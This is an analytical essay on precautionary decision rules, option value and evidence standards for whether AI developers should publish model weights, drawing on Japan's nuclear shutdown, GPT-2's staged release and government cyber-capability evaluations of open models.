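1. **Nobody knows anything about the probabilities.** Developers know little about the chance of a catastrophe, but they can learn something from tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. If they can defend a range such as 1 to 10 per cent, the condition fails.
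2. **The precaution ensures that there will be no catastrophe.** One company that withholds its weights can't ensure this, since a thief may steal them, or a competitor may publish an equally capable model. An agreement that bound every developer would come closer.
3. **The precaution costs very little.** In the example, keeping a benign model closed gives up 8 of the 10 points that release would have brought. For real models the size of the loss is in dispute, but the hospitals and researchers who rely on open weights would not call it minimal.
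4. **Every alternative to the precaution might end in catastrophe.** Releasing might. Waiting might too if the tests are poor, but in the example it costs 5 points at worst, so keeping the model closed isn't the only way to avoid disaster.

Some releases come closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose only fifty laboratories have any use for a specialised model that redesigns viruses. The developer would lose little by giving those laboratories vetted access, while publishing the weights might be catastrophic. Basing the decision on the worst case would be much easier to defend for this model than for a general chatbot.

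Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, other rules usually lead to the same choice, so the agreement is no evidence for maximin in particular. In the example, suppose keeping the model closed brought +9 if the model was benign, which would give up almost no benefit, and the only alternative was to release it. Minimax regret would then favour keeping it closed, with a maximum regret of 1 against 100. So would expected value if the probability of danger was above about 1 per cent. Once the precaution means giving up a large benefit, the rules again recommend different choices, and Gardiner's conditions no longer help to choose among them.

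*There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution. It replaces Gardiner's principle with a few precautionary practices from navigation. These practices may better describe how careful people behave, but a regulator who must explain a refusal to a developer will probably need something closer to a rule.

### Precaution against every option

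The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more basic objection that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything. A regulation can also cause harm, so a principle that forbids whatever might cause serious harm forbids the regulation too. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

The objection applies to open weights. Releasing a model's weights might help someone make a weapon, and withholding them might leave a security team without the tool it needed to stop an attack. Waiting might carry some of both risks. Someone who required proof of harmlessness would have to reject all three options, but the developer has to choose one.

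Steel describes this as one half of a dilemma. The weak form of the principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, seems true but trivial, and the strong form seems to contradict itself. Steel also finds several common replies inadequate. One is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but the evidence that the precaution is harmful may also reach that minimum. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, a surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection need not consider the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect.

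A third reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the duty not to release a dangerous product outweighs the duty to supply a useful one. This may be persuasive for a company deciding about its own model. It doesn't work for a government, because passing a regulation is also an action, and the government would be responsible for the harm the regulation caused.

Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Any use of the precautionary principle has to specify the harm, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution should follow. Consistency requires that the same specification not also count against the precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test.

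The specification "if an action might possibly lead to severe harm, forbid it" forbids releasing a model's weights, but it also forbids withholding them, since the withheld model might have helped to stop an epidemic. It therefore fails the consistency test and cannot justify keeping a model closed.

Another specification is "if there is scientific evidence that an action could contribute to irreversible mass harm, choose a safer alternative". Suppose tests show that the model gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, and nobody has similar evidence that withholding it would lead to harm on that scale. The specification then counts against release, but not against waiting or keeping the model closed. Efficiency favours waiting, because if the model is benign, waiting gives up 3 points of benefit and keeping it closed gives up 8.

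Steel's test answers the charge that precaution must always contradict itself. It doesn't settle every dispute, because people can still choose different specifications. A supporter of open models might ask for evidence of an actual attack, while an opponent might accept a worrying test result. They would then be arguing about the standard of proof. But the test requires each of them to apply the same standard to the harm they fear most and to the harm their own policy might do.

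Steel also holds that scientific uncertainty should not become a reason for endless delay. A developer that chooses "wait, test, then decide" should therefore set a date for the decision, because without one it has in practice chosen to keep the model closed.

### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

The clearest attempt to measure the harm from a large precaution comes from Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within 14 months Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* describes the closures as temporary shutdowns for mandatory inspections under new safety standards, but only five reactors were running in February 2018.

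*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2020) examines the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by around 10 per cent in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and by up to about 40 per cent in regions that had relied on it. People then used less electricity, especially in winter. Very cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more, presumably because households there had heated their homes less.

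Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that Japan's halt to nuclear production after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. They counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that the halt had caused "more harm than good".

That conclusion goes too far, because they compared the shutdown with the accident that came before it, and the shutdown could not have saved anyone who died in that accident. The right comparison is with the number of people who would have died in later accidents if the reactors had kept running, which the study does not estimate. That number may well be small, which would support their view, but it could also be large, and the earthquake had just shown that the old safety standards were inadequate. When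 a journal published the work in 2021 as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, the title no longer mentioned the precautionary principle.

Even the comparison they did make depends on extrapolation. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 they attributed to the accident. The national figure would be about 4,600 if the rest of Japan was affected equally, but people outside the big cities may heat their homes differently. The accident's toll is also uncertain. According to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), officials had recorded 3,810 indirect deaths from the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident together by the end of 2025. Officials record a death only if the family successfully applies for condolence money, so the true number is probably higher.

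Other researchers disagree about the size and cause of the harm. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) studied the government's campaigns to save electricity, which set regional targets of up to 15 per cent and urged people to use fans instead of air conditioning. They estimated that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mostly among older people and especially on very hot days. They calculated that higher prices explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. Since the regions that relied most on nuclear power tended to get both larger price rises and higher targets, the campaigns may have caused some of the winter deaths that Neidell and colleagues attributed to prices.

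In *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues expected to find more deaths from heat but found fewer. In the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use most, the heat-related risk of death fell by 5 to 9 per cent after the earthquake, while it barely changed elsewhere. Their result may conflict with He and Tanaka's partly because their data ended in 2012 instead of 2015, and because they grouped prefectures by actual cuts in electricity use instead of official targets. The publicity may also have led people to take better care of themselves and their older relatives in the heat. Kim and colleagues studied only the warm months, so their result casts doubt on He and Tanaka's estimate but not on the winter deaths.

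The shutdown probably still caused some winter deaths, but nobody has shown that it caused more deaths than it prevented. The study's main lesson for AI is that the harm from a precaution can be real and hard to see, since death certificates don't list the price of electricity as a cause. A developer should not assume that keeping a model closed can do no harm. In the example, keeping the model closed is the maximin choice because it scores 0. If keeping it closed meant that defenders missed an attack, and it scored −6 instead, the maximin choice would be waiting, which scores −5. A change of 6 points, on a scale where disaster is −100, would therefore change the choice under the most cautious rule.

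### A strict rule where ruin is possible

All of these rules treat a disaster as a loss of some definite size. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that this is wrong when the disaster is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. They would forbid any action that carries a suspected risk of ruin unless its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

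One of the two main arguments for precaution is that small risks accumulate when they are repeated. A gambler who takes a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything will probably be fine. But if the gamble is reasonable once, it seems reasonable again, and the chance of ruin reaches 50 per cent after about 7,000 gambles and 99 per cent after about 46,000. A society that accepts every technology with a tiny chance of ending the world accumulates risk in the same way.

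Their other argument treats the loss from ruin as infinite because ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is still infinite, and no finite benefit can make up for it. If the −100 in the example became minus infinity, the developer could never release the model, however unlikely the danger.

Taleb and colleagues reserve the strict rule for the very few cases where harm could spread through the whole system and its distribution has "fat tails", which means that a single event can outweigh all the others together. Deaths from pandemics have fat tails, but deaths from heart attacks don't, because no single day could account for most of a year's total. For everything else they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That includes small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local, so the deaths in Japan are no argument against their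 rule. They argue that genetically modified crops fall under the strict rule because the plants can spread and crossbreed until nobody can remove them.

This also shapes their answer to Sunstein, whom they accuse of failing to distinguish local harm from global ruin. They give a similar answer to people who say a precautionary society would never cross the road. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't spread to everybody else. They are also wary of precautions that add something new to a complicated system, since these can create new risks, and generally prefer to remove the cause of the danger.

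Open weights resemble the crops in that copies spread and nobody can recall them. But copies of a model can spread everywhere without spreading harm, as those of many small models already have. The strict rule would apply to a release only if someone could describe a plausible way for it to lead to global and irreversible harm, such as by helping to create an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people could not control. A model that makes fraud easier could do great damage, but society could recover from it.

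The argument from repetition is sound as long as the risk stays about the same each time. If the risk falls fast enough, ruin is no longer inevitable. Suppose the first gamble carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later one carries half the risk of the one before. The total chance of ruin then stays below two in 10,000, even if the gambling never ends. So the argument is strongest against a series of releases in which safety doesn't improve, and weaker if developers learn from each release how to make the next one safer.

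A more serious problem with the argument from infinite loss is that it applies to every option. There is some tiny chance that a withheld model would have helped prevent a natural pandemic from destroying civilisation. If that chance is above zero, withholding the model also has an infinite expected loss, and the developer can't compare one infinity with another. This is a version of Sunstein's objection that is harder to answer.

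Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are small enough to treat as zero. Life on Earth has survived natural shocks for some three billion years, so leaving things alone has a long record of safety. They also reject the argument that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine, which they compare to urging poor people to play Russian roulette when there are safer ways to feed them. Both replies are reasonable when the alternative is to leave nature alone. They are weaker for AI, because a developer that withholds a model still leaves the world with the other models, laboratories and weapons that people have already built, none of which has a comparable record of safety.

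A developer can keep most of the caution of an infinite loss by using a very large finite one. If a dangerous release lost a million points instead of 100, and waiting still lost only 5, the break-even probability between releasing and waiting would fall from 3.1 per cent to about three in a million. That is nearly as strict as a ban for any model that might plausibly cause such a disaster. A finite loss also lets the developer compare a large chance of ruin with a very small one, and account for the chance of ruin from waiting as well as from releasing. But the loss from waiting then stays low only if tests almost never miss a model capable of causing ruin, and no developer has such tests yet.

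## Weighing what cannot be undone and what waiting can teach

A developer can't take back published weights, so waiting to publish them preserves its chance to act on what it learns in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value." It can justify waiting even for a developer that only wants to maximize expected value.

### Where option value comes from

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. They considered decisions such as clearing land, which people can do at any time but can't easily undo. The OECD's cost-benefit analysis chapter *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic material.

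An owner who waits can preserve the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it turns out to be ordinary. After waiting, preserving a valuable forest brings 320 in total and preserving an ordinary one brings 60, while clearing brings 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing to preserve the forest whatever happens. An owner who clears it immediately gets the crops sooner but gives up any chance of the 320. Cost-benefit analysts usually compare clearing now with preserving forever. On Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, clearing now also has to beat waiting, which is a stricter test.

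The argument works only if the owner is uncertain, can't reverse the decision, and will learn something by waiting. As the OECD chapter points out, there is nothing to gain from delay if the owner won't learn anything.

Few researchers have measured option value, and their results vary a lot. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified some extra conservation, but that ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost people attached to committing at once, without another year to learn, was more than 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water. The Costa Rican result suggests that AI developers may gain more from a better estimate of how bad a dangerous release would be than from a refined calculation of option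 value.

### The release example with a test

In the earlier example, releasing the model now scored 10 points if it was benign and −100 if it was dangerous. Releasing a benign model after a delay scored 7, and keeping the model closed scored 2 or 0. If the probability of danger is 5 per cent, releasing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

With a perfect test, the developer could wait, then release the model if it was benign and keep it closed if it was dangerous, for an expected value of 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 0 = 6.65. If the developer waited, learned nothing and released the model anyway, the expected value would be 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 100 = 1.65. The delay would have reduced the benefit without preventing any harm. Keeping the model closed would be only slightly better, at 1.9.

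There are two ways to value the test using these numbers. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. Here the value of learning is 4.75 (6.65 minus 1.9), and the net value of waiting is 2.15 (6.65 minus the 4.5 from releasing now). A developer that used the larger number to justify a delay would be leaving out what is lost by delaying.

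Real tests miss things. If a test catches a share s of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth 1.65 + 5s. This is higher than 4.5 only if s is above 0.57, so the test has to catch at least 57 per cent of dangerous models for waiting to pay. A test that caught half of them might sound useful, but waiting for it would be worth only 4.15. (The original table gave waiting a score of −5 if the model was dangerous, which is what a test that missed one dangerous model in twenty would produce.)

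A test that gives false alarms has to catch a larger share of dangerous models, because each false alarm leads the developer to keep a benign model closed and get 2 points instead of 7. If the test wrongly flags 10 per cent of benign models, it has to catch 66.5 per cent of the dangerous ones.

The test also has to be better when danger is less likely. At a 3 per cent probability of danger and with no false alarms, it would have to catch 97 per cent of dangerous models to justify waiting, because there would be little expected harm to prevent and the losses from delay would be almost as large. A mediocre test can therefore justify waiting for a developer with real doubts about its model, but not for one that thinks its model is very probably safe.

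### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

People also argue against precaution by asking why we should make sacrifices now if researchers will know much more in five years. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when this argument is right. They imagined a product that people enjoy now but that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on the total amount used. They then compared two economies that face the same risk, except that scientists in one will learn more before people decide how much to use next.

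Expecting to learn more later has two opposite effects on how much people should use today. Better information will let them match their later use to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off, which makes it reasonable to use more now. But their later use will also depend on news that could be very good or very bad. That makes the future less certain, so cautious people use less now to prepare for it.

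Which effect is stronger depends on people's utility function v, which describes how well off they are at each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future motivates them to save. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning reduces use today only if P is greater than 2A. This condition is sufficient when the damage can take only two values, as in the release example, but not for every kind of risk.

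For one common family of utility functions, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ measures relative risk aversion. P then exceeds 2A exactly when γ is below 1, but economists' estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, better information cut the best level of use today from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove what had built up. With γ at 2 and the same limit on removal, better information could raise or lower the best level of use.

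Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". They found that irreversible damage, by itself, always favours more caution in their model. But they point out that precautions can be irreversible too. Someone who has paid for pollution controls can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later found that irreversibility justifies caution in more cases than economists had recognised, although not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

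A single open release is much like clearing the forest because the developer either publishes the weights or doesn't, so the simple argument for option value applies. A government deciding how quickly a whole industry may publish more capable models is closer to the case Gollier and colleagues studied, because it can choose any pace and the harm may build up. The prospect of more research isn't enough to justify a slower pace. The government also has to explain why the harm would be hard to reverse and what the research is likely to settle in time.

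### How rivals shorten the wait

A developer's test may also come too late, because other companies may publish similar weights before it ends. Let r be the chance that a rival publishes an equally capable model just before a perfect test ends, and assume that the rival's model is dangerous whenever the developer's is. If the rival publishes a dangerous model, the harm happens despite the test, so waiting is worth 6.65 − 5r. Releasing immediately is better once r is above 43 per cent.

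How much people lose by waiting depends on when the rival publishes. If it published on the first day of the wait, people would get the benefits and the harm straight away whatever the developer did, so they would lose very little. Waiting is worst when the rival publishes late, after people have gone without the model for months. The 43 per cent figure is also based on the assumption that a delayed disaster is no better than an immediate one, which is too pessimistic if defenders use the extra months well.

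The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how long such delays might last. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these simulations as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and because the networks had no active defenders.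 It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The estimate covers only cyber ability. A broader comparison in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on outside data, put the gap at four to eight months.

The gap seems to have lasted through some large advances in closed models. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was well below the latest closed models. Moonshot published the weights of a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on three new simulated networks it matched a closed Anthropic model from June. Even if the gap stays steady, the models anyone can download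 keep getting more capable.

If a company with the leading closed model withholds its weights, that may keep similar ones out of public hands for roughly four to seven months. A three-month test would probably finish within that period, but a two-year study probably wouldn't. A company whose model only matches the best open ones may have much less time, because its closest rival could publish its own weights next week.

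Rivalry also makes waiting less likely. Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. In the case of AI, one reason is that a company that waits loses customers, while everybody, including its competitors, shares the safety it provides. If the leading developers all agreed to wait, r would fall and each company's test would be worth more.

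### What restriction can make permanent

The case for waiting depends on a developer being able to open a closed model later and still get most of the benefit, which may not be possible. In discussing global warming, the OECD chapter describes an irreversible loss on each side, since the money spent on controls and the old climate may both be unrecoverable. Restricting open weights can also cause lasting losses.

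One is lost research. AISI says some kinds of safety research, including some by its own staff, need access to a model's weights. If outside researchers can't examine a capable model for two years, they may find its flaws two years late, after many companies have built on it. Vetted access would avoid only part of this loss.

A second drawback is concentrated power. If only a few companies can offer the most capable models, they may use the income to build better ones and gain more influence over the rules. Publishing an old model later might do little to help competitors catch up.

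People can also become dependent on whatever they start with. A hospital that builds its software around one company's service may find it expensive to switch, and countries can become dependent in the same way. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban on open models would leave their development to China, which already makes most of the capable ones, and that other countries would come to rely on Chinese models that might be less safe. This is an opinion piece about a national ban, so it is weak evidence against one developer taking three months to test a model. But it does suggest that a ban in one country might reduce that country's influence without making the world safer.

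These losses grow with time. In the example, with a perfect test and no rivals, waiting is better than immediate release only if a benign model is still worth more than 4.74 points when it comes out. If the model lost one of its original 10 points with each month of delay, the developer could wait just over five months.

Most of these losses are hard to reverse but not impossible. Researchers can resume their work and customers can eventually change suppliers, but the deaths from an engineered pandemic would be permanent. So the lasting losses from restriction are a strong argument against long or indefinite delays when the feared harm is moderate, and a weaker one when the harm could be catastrophic.

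### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried waiting in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could write a page or more of coherent text, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

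In February it published only the smallest of four versions. It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. In May it adopted staged release, a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm between releases.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a paper but withheld the training code and data |
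| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four versions and began sharing the two largest with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting the model's text |

OpenAI originally listed the two smallest GPT-2 models at 117 million and 345 million parameters. It released the full model on 5 November 2019, the same day ADTmag published *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*.

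Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce convincing text with that version, whether anyone was misusing the earlier ones, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others might publish something similar. In August, OpenAI said it had also recruited four outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the model's text after the model was trained further.

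The Cornell researchers found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects the combined work of the model and a human editor. Later, readers rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The Middlebury researchers showed they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

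OpenAI's detection tool caught about 95 per cent of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model. In August the company had said that a practical detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, so it recommended combining the tool with human judgement and other evidence. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It could not monitor how people used their own copies, and it admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

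Critics had begun predicting the plan's weaknesses the day after the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation could train a similar model in a month for about $50,000, perhaps twice that with trial and error. He thought withholding GPT-2 might therefore give people a couple of months to prepare, and that this was worth having. But it would also keep the model from small organisations that might help defend against it, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own. Howard said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

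Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, supported OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model even though he thought someone would probably publish an equivalent within months. He argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the model could flood online discussions with fake opinions. He thought the main benefit of withholding it was that researchers and lawmakers would start discussing such decisions before the stakes were higher.

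The copy appeared in August, about six months after the announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, trained and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's basic estimate, and reported performance similar to GPT-2's on most of the standard tests they used. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But the company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model, both kept their largest versions private at first.

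Opinion remained divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment.

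OpenAI learned something by waiting. Credibility rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million versions but by only 0.19 points between the 774-million version and the full model, and OpenAI said the smaller second increase made it more inclined to publish. It is less clear that any result would have stopped the release. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the latest version could change its plan, but it didn't say what kind of finding would be enough. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had continued with the original stages to provide a complete test case. If no result could have changed its mind, the wait had no option value for the release decision, although it gave other people time to study the model and prepare.

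The GPT-2 episode counts against delays that depend on nobody else being able to do the same work, especially when the developer has already published a description of it. It doesn't prove that warnings about open release are overblown in general, as some people claim. OpenAI couldn't have known in February what it knew in November, and society could have recovered from the harms it feared. The ease of copying GPT-2 would also matter less for a model that only a handful of companies could afford to train.

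Restriction also had an unplanned effect. To copy GPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen had to rebuild its training data, which they published as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month. That benefit came from the students sharing the dataset openly, but they built it only because OpenAI had withheld its own.

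OpenAI had chosen its own partners, and a partner chosen this way may worry about losing access after an unflattering report. To make staging more informative, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access and that independent audits take place during the staged release.

Staging also requires the developer to keep control of the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days, while substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or years.

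## Deciding how much evidence a precaution needs

Developers and governments rarely have proof of a danger when they must decide whether to guard against it. They need some idea of how probable the danger must be to justify a precaution, which depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how large a loss it would prevent.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and nobody takes the precaution, the loss is L. If p is the probability that the danger is real, doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L. For example, a precaution that costs 1 million euros and would prevent a loss of 100 million is worth taking if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely.

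The earlier release example gives the same result in this form. For waiting, C is 3 points. If the model is dangerous, waiting leaves the developer 95 points better off after subtracting C, so the loss averted, L, is 98 points and C/L is 3/98, or 3.1 per cent. For keeping the model closed instead of releasing it, C is 8 points and L is 108, so this precaution needs a probability of danger above 7.4 per cent.

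Anyone who feels that a government should act only if a danger is more likely than not, as many people do, is treating the loss as only twice the cost of the precaution, because a 50 per cent threshold for p means that C/L is one half.

| Probability required before acting | Size of loss for which this is the right requirement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times the cost of the precaution |
| 67% | 1.5 times |
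| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Hansen and Tickner think that regulators often look for about 67 per cent confidence before they take preventive action. That may be sensible for a food dye with a mild side effect. But requiring that much confidence for an engineered pandemic would imply that the pandemic was only 1.5 times as bad as the cost of preventing it.

The formula assumes that the precaution works completely. If the precaution prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL). A developer that expects rivals to cause four-fifths of the harm anyway would need a probability of 37 per cent, instead of 7.4, to justify keeping its model closed. The formula also compares the precaution only with doing nothing, so a measure can pass the test even if another would work as well at lower cost. And it adds up costs regardless of who bears them. The cost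 of restricting open models falls mostly on the people who would have used them, while everyone gets the protection.

Finally, the formula needs a value for p, and it treats a guess of 1 per cent the same as an estimate of 1 per cent based on decades of accident records. Much of the dispute about evidence and AI policy is about what a government should do when it has only a guess.

### The evidence dilemma

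Governments that act on little evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is especially difficult with AI because models change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly.

Part of the delay is technical. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a regulator who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

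Companies also know things about their models that outsiders don't, including which safety problems came up during development. Outsiders can't easily find out for themselves, because the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Waiting for evidence doesn't help much if a company already has it and has no reason to publish it.

In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. "Cannot rule it out" is a far lower standard than "more likely than not", but it was reasonable here because the burden of adding filters is very small compared with the harm of a biological attack. The same test result would be a weaker argument for cancelling a release, which is a much bigger sacrifice. The decision is harder for developers of open models, who may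 not be able to rely on filters because users can remove them.

### The case for a high standard

In September 2024, during the debate over a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks. They wrote that the evidence for "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

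The formula supports half of this. A policy that commits a country to large costs has a high C, so it does need more evidence than a cheap one. But the threshold also falls as the possible loss grows, and the principle as stated leaves that out. It would require the same evidence for a costly measure against a moderate harm as for an equally costly measure against a catastrophe.

They also don't define "high". If it means scientific consensus, nobody can currently meet that standard. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, develop one. He based his proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has published six full assessments in 37 years. He acknowledges that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but an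 AI panel would have to work much faster than the climate panel to help a developer decide whether to publish a model this spring.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more fundamentally that governments have no usable value of p for human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a reliable model. Scientists can do some of both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often a large one should occur. For extinction from AI, forecasters have no similar events to count and no such model, so they have to rely on personal judgement.

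Experts differ widely on the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The expert forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Track records can't show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was the worse of the two.

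How much this disagreement matters depends on C/L. Both medians are high enough to justify a precaution that is worth taking at anything above 0.1 per cent, but too low to justify one that needs 20 per cent. If the threshold is between 0.38 and 3 per cent, the government has to choose which group to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it has no good way to choose.

But a government can't escape the problem by refusing to name a probability. If it turns down a precaution whose C/L is 1 per cent, it is acting as though the danger is less likely than that. Aryeh Englander raised a similar difficulty in the reader discussion at AI Snake Oil. If the forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how can anyone be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also believe? Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*,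 defends forecasts of such rare events as useful, including for policy. (She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus.)

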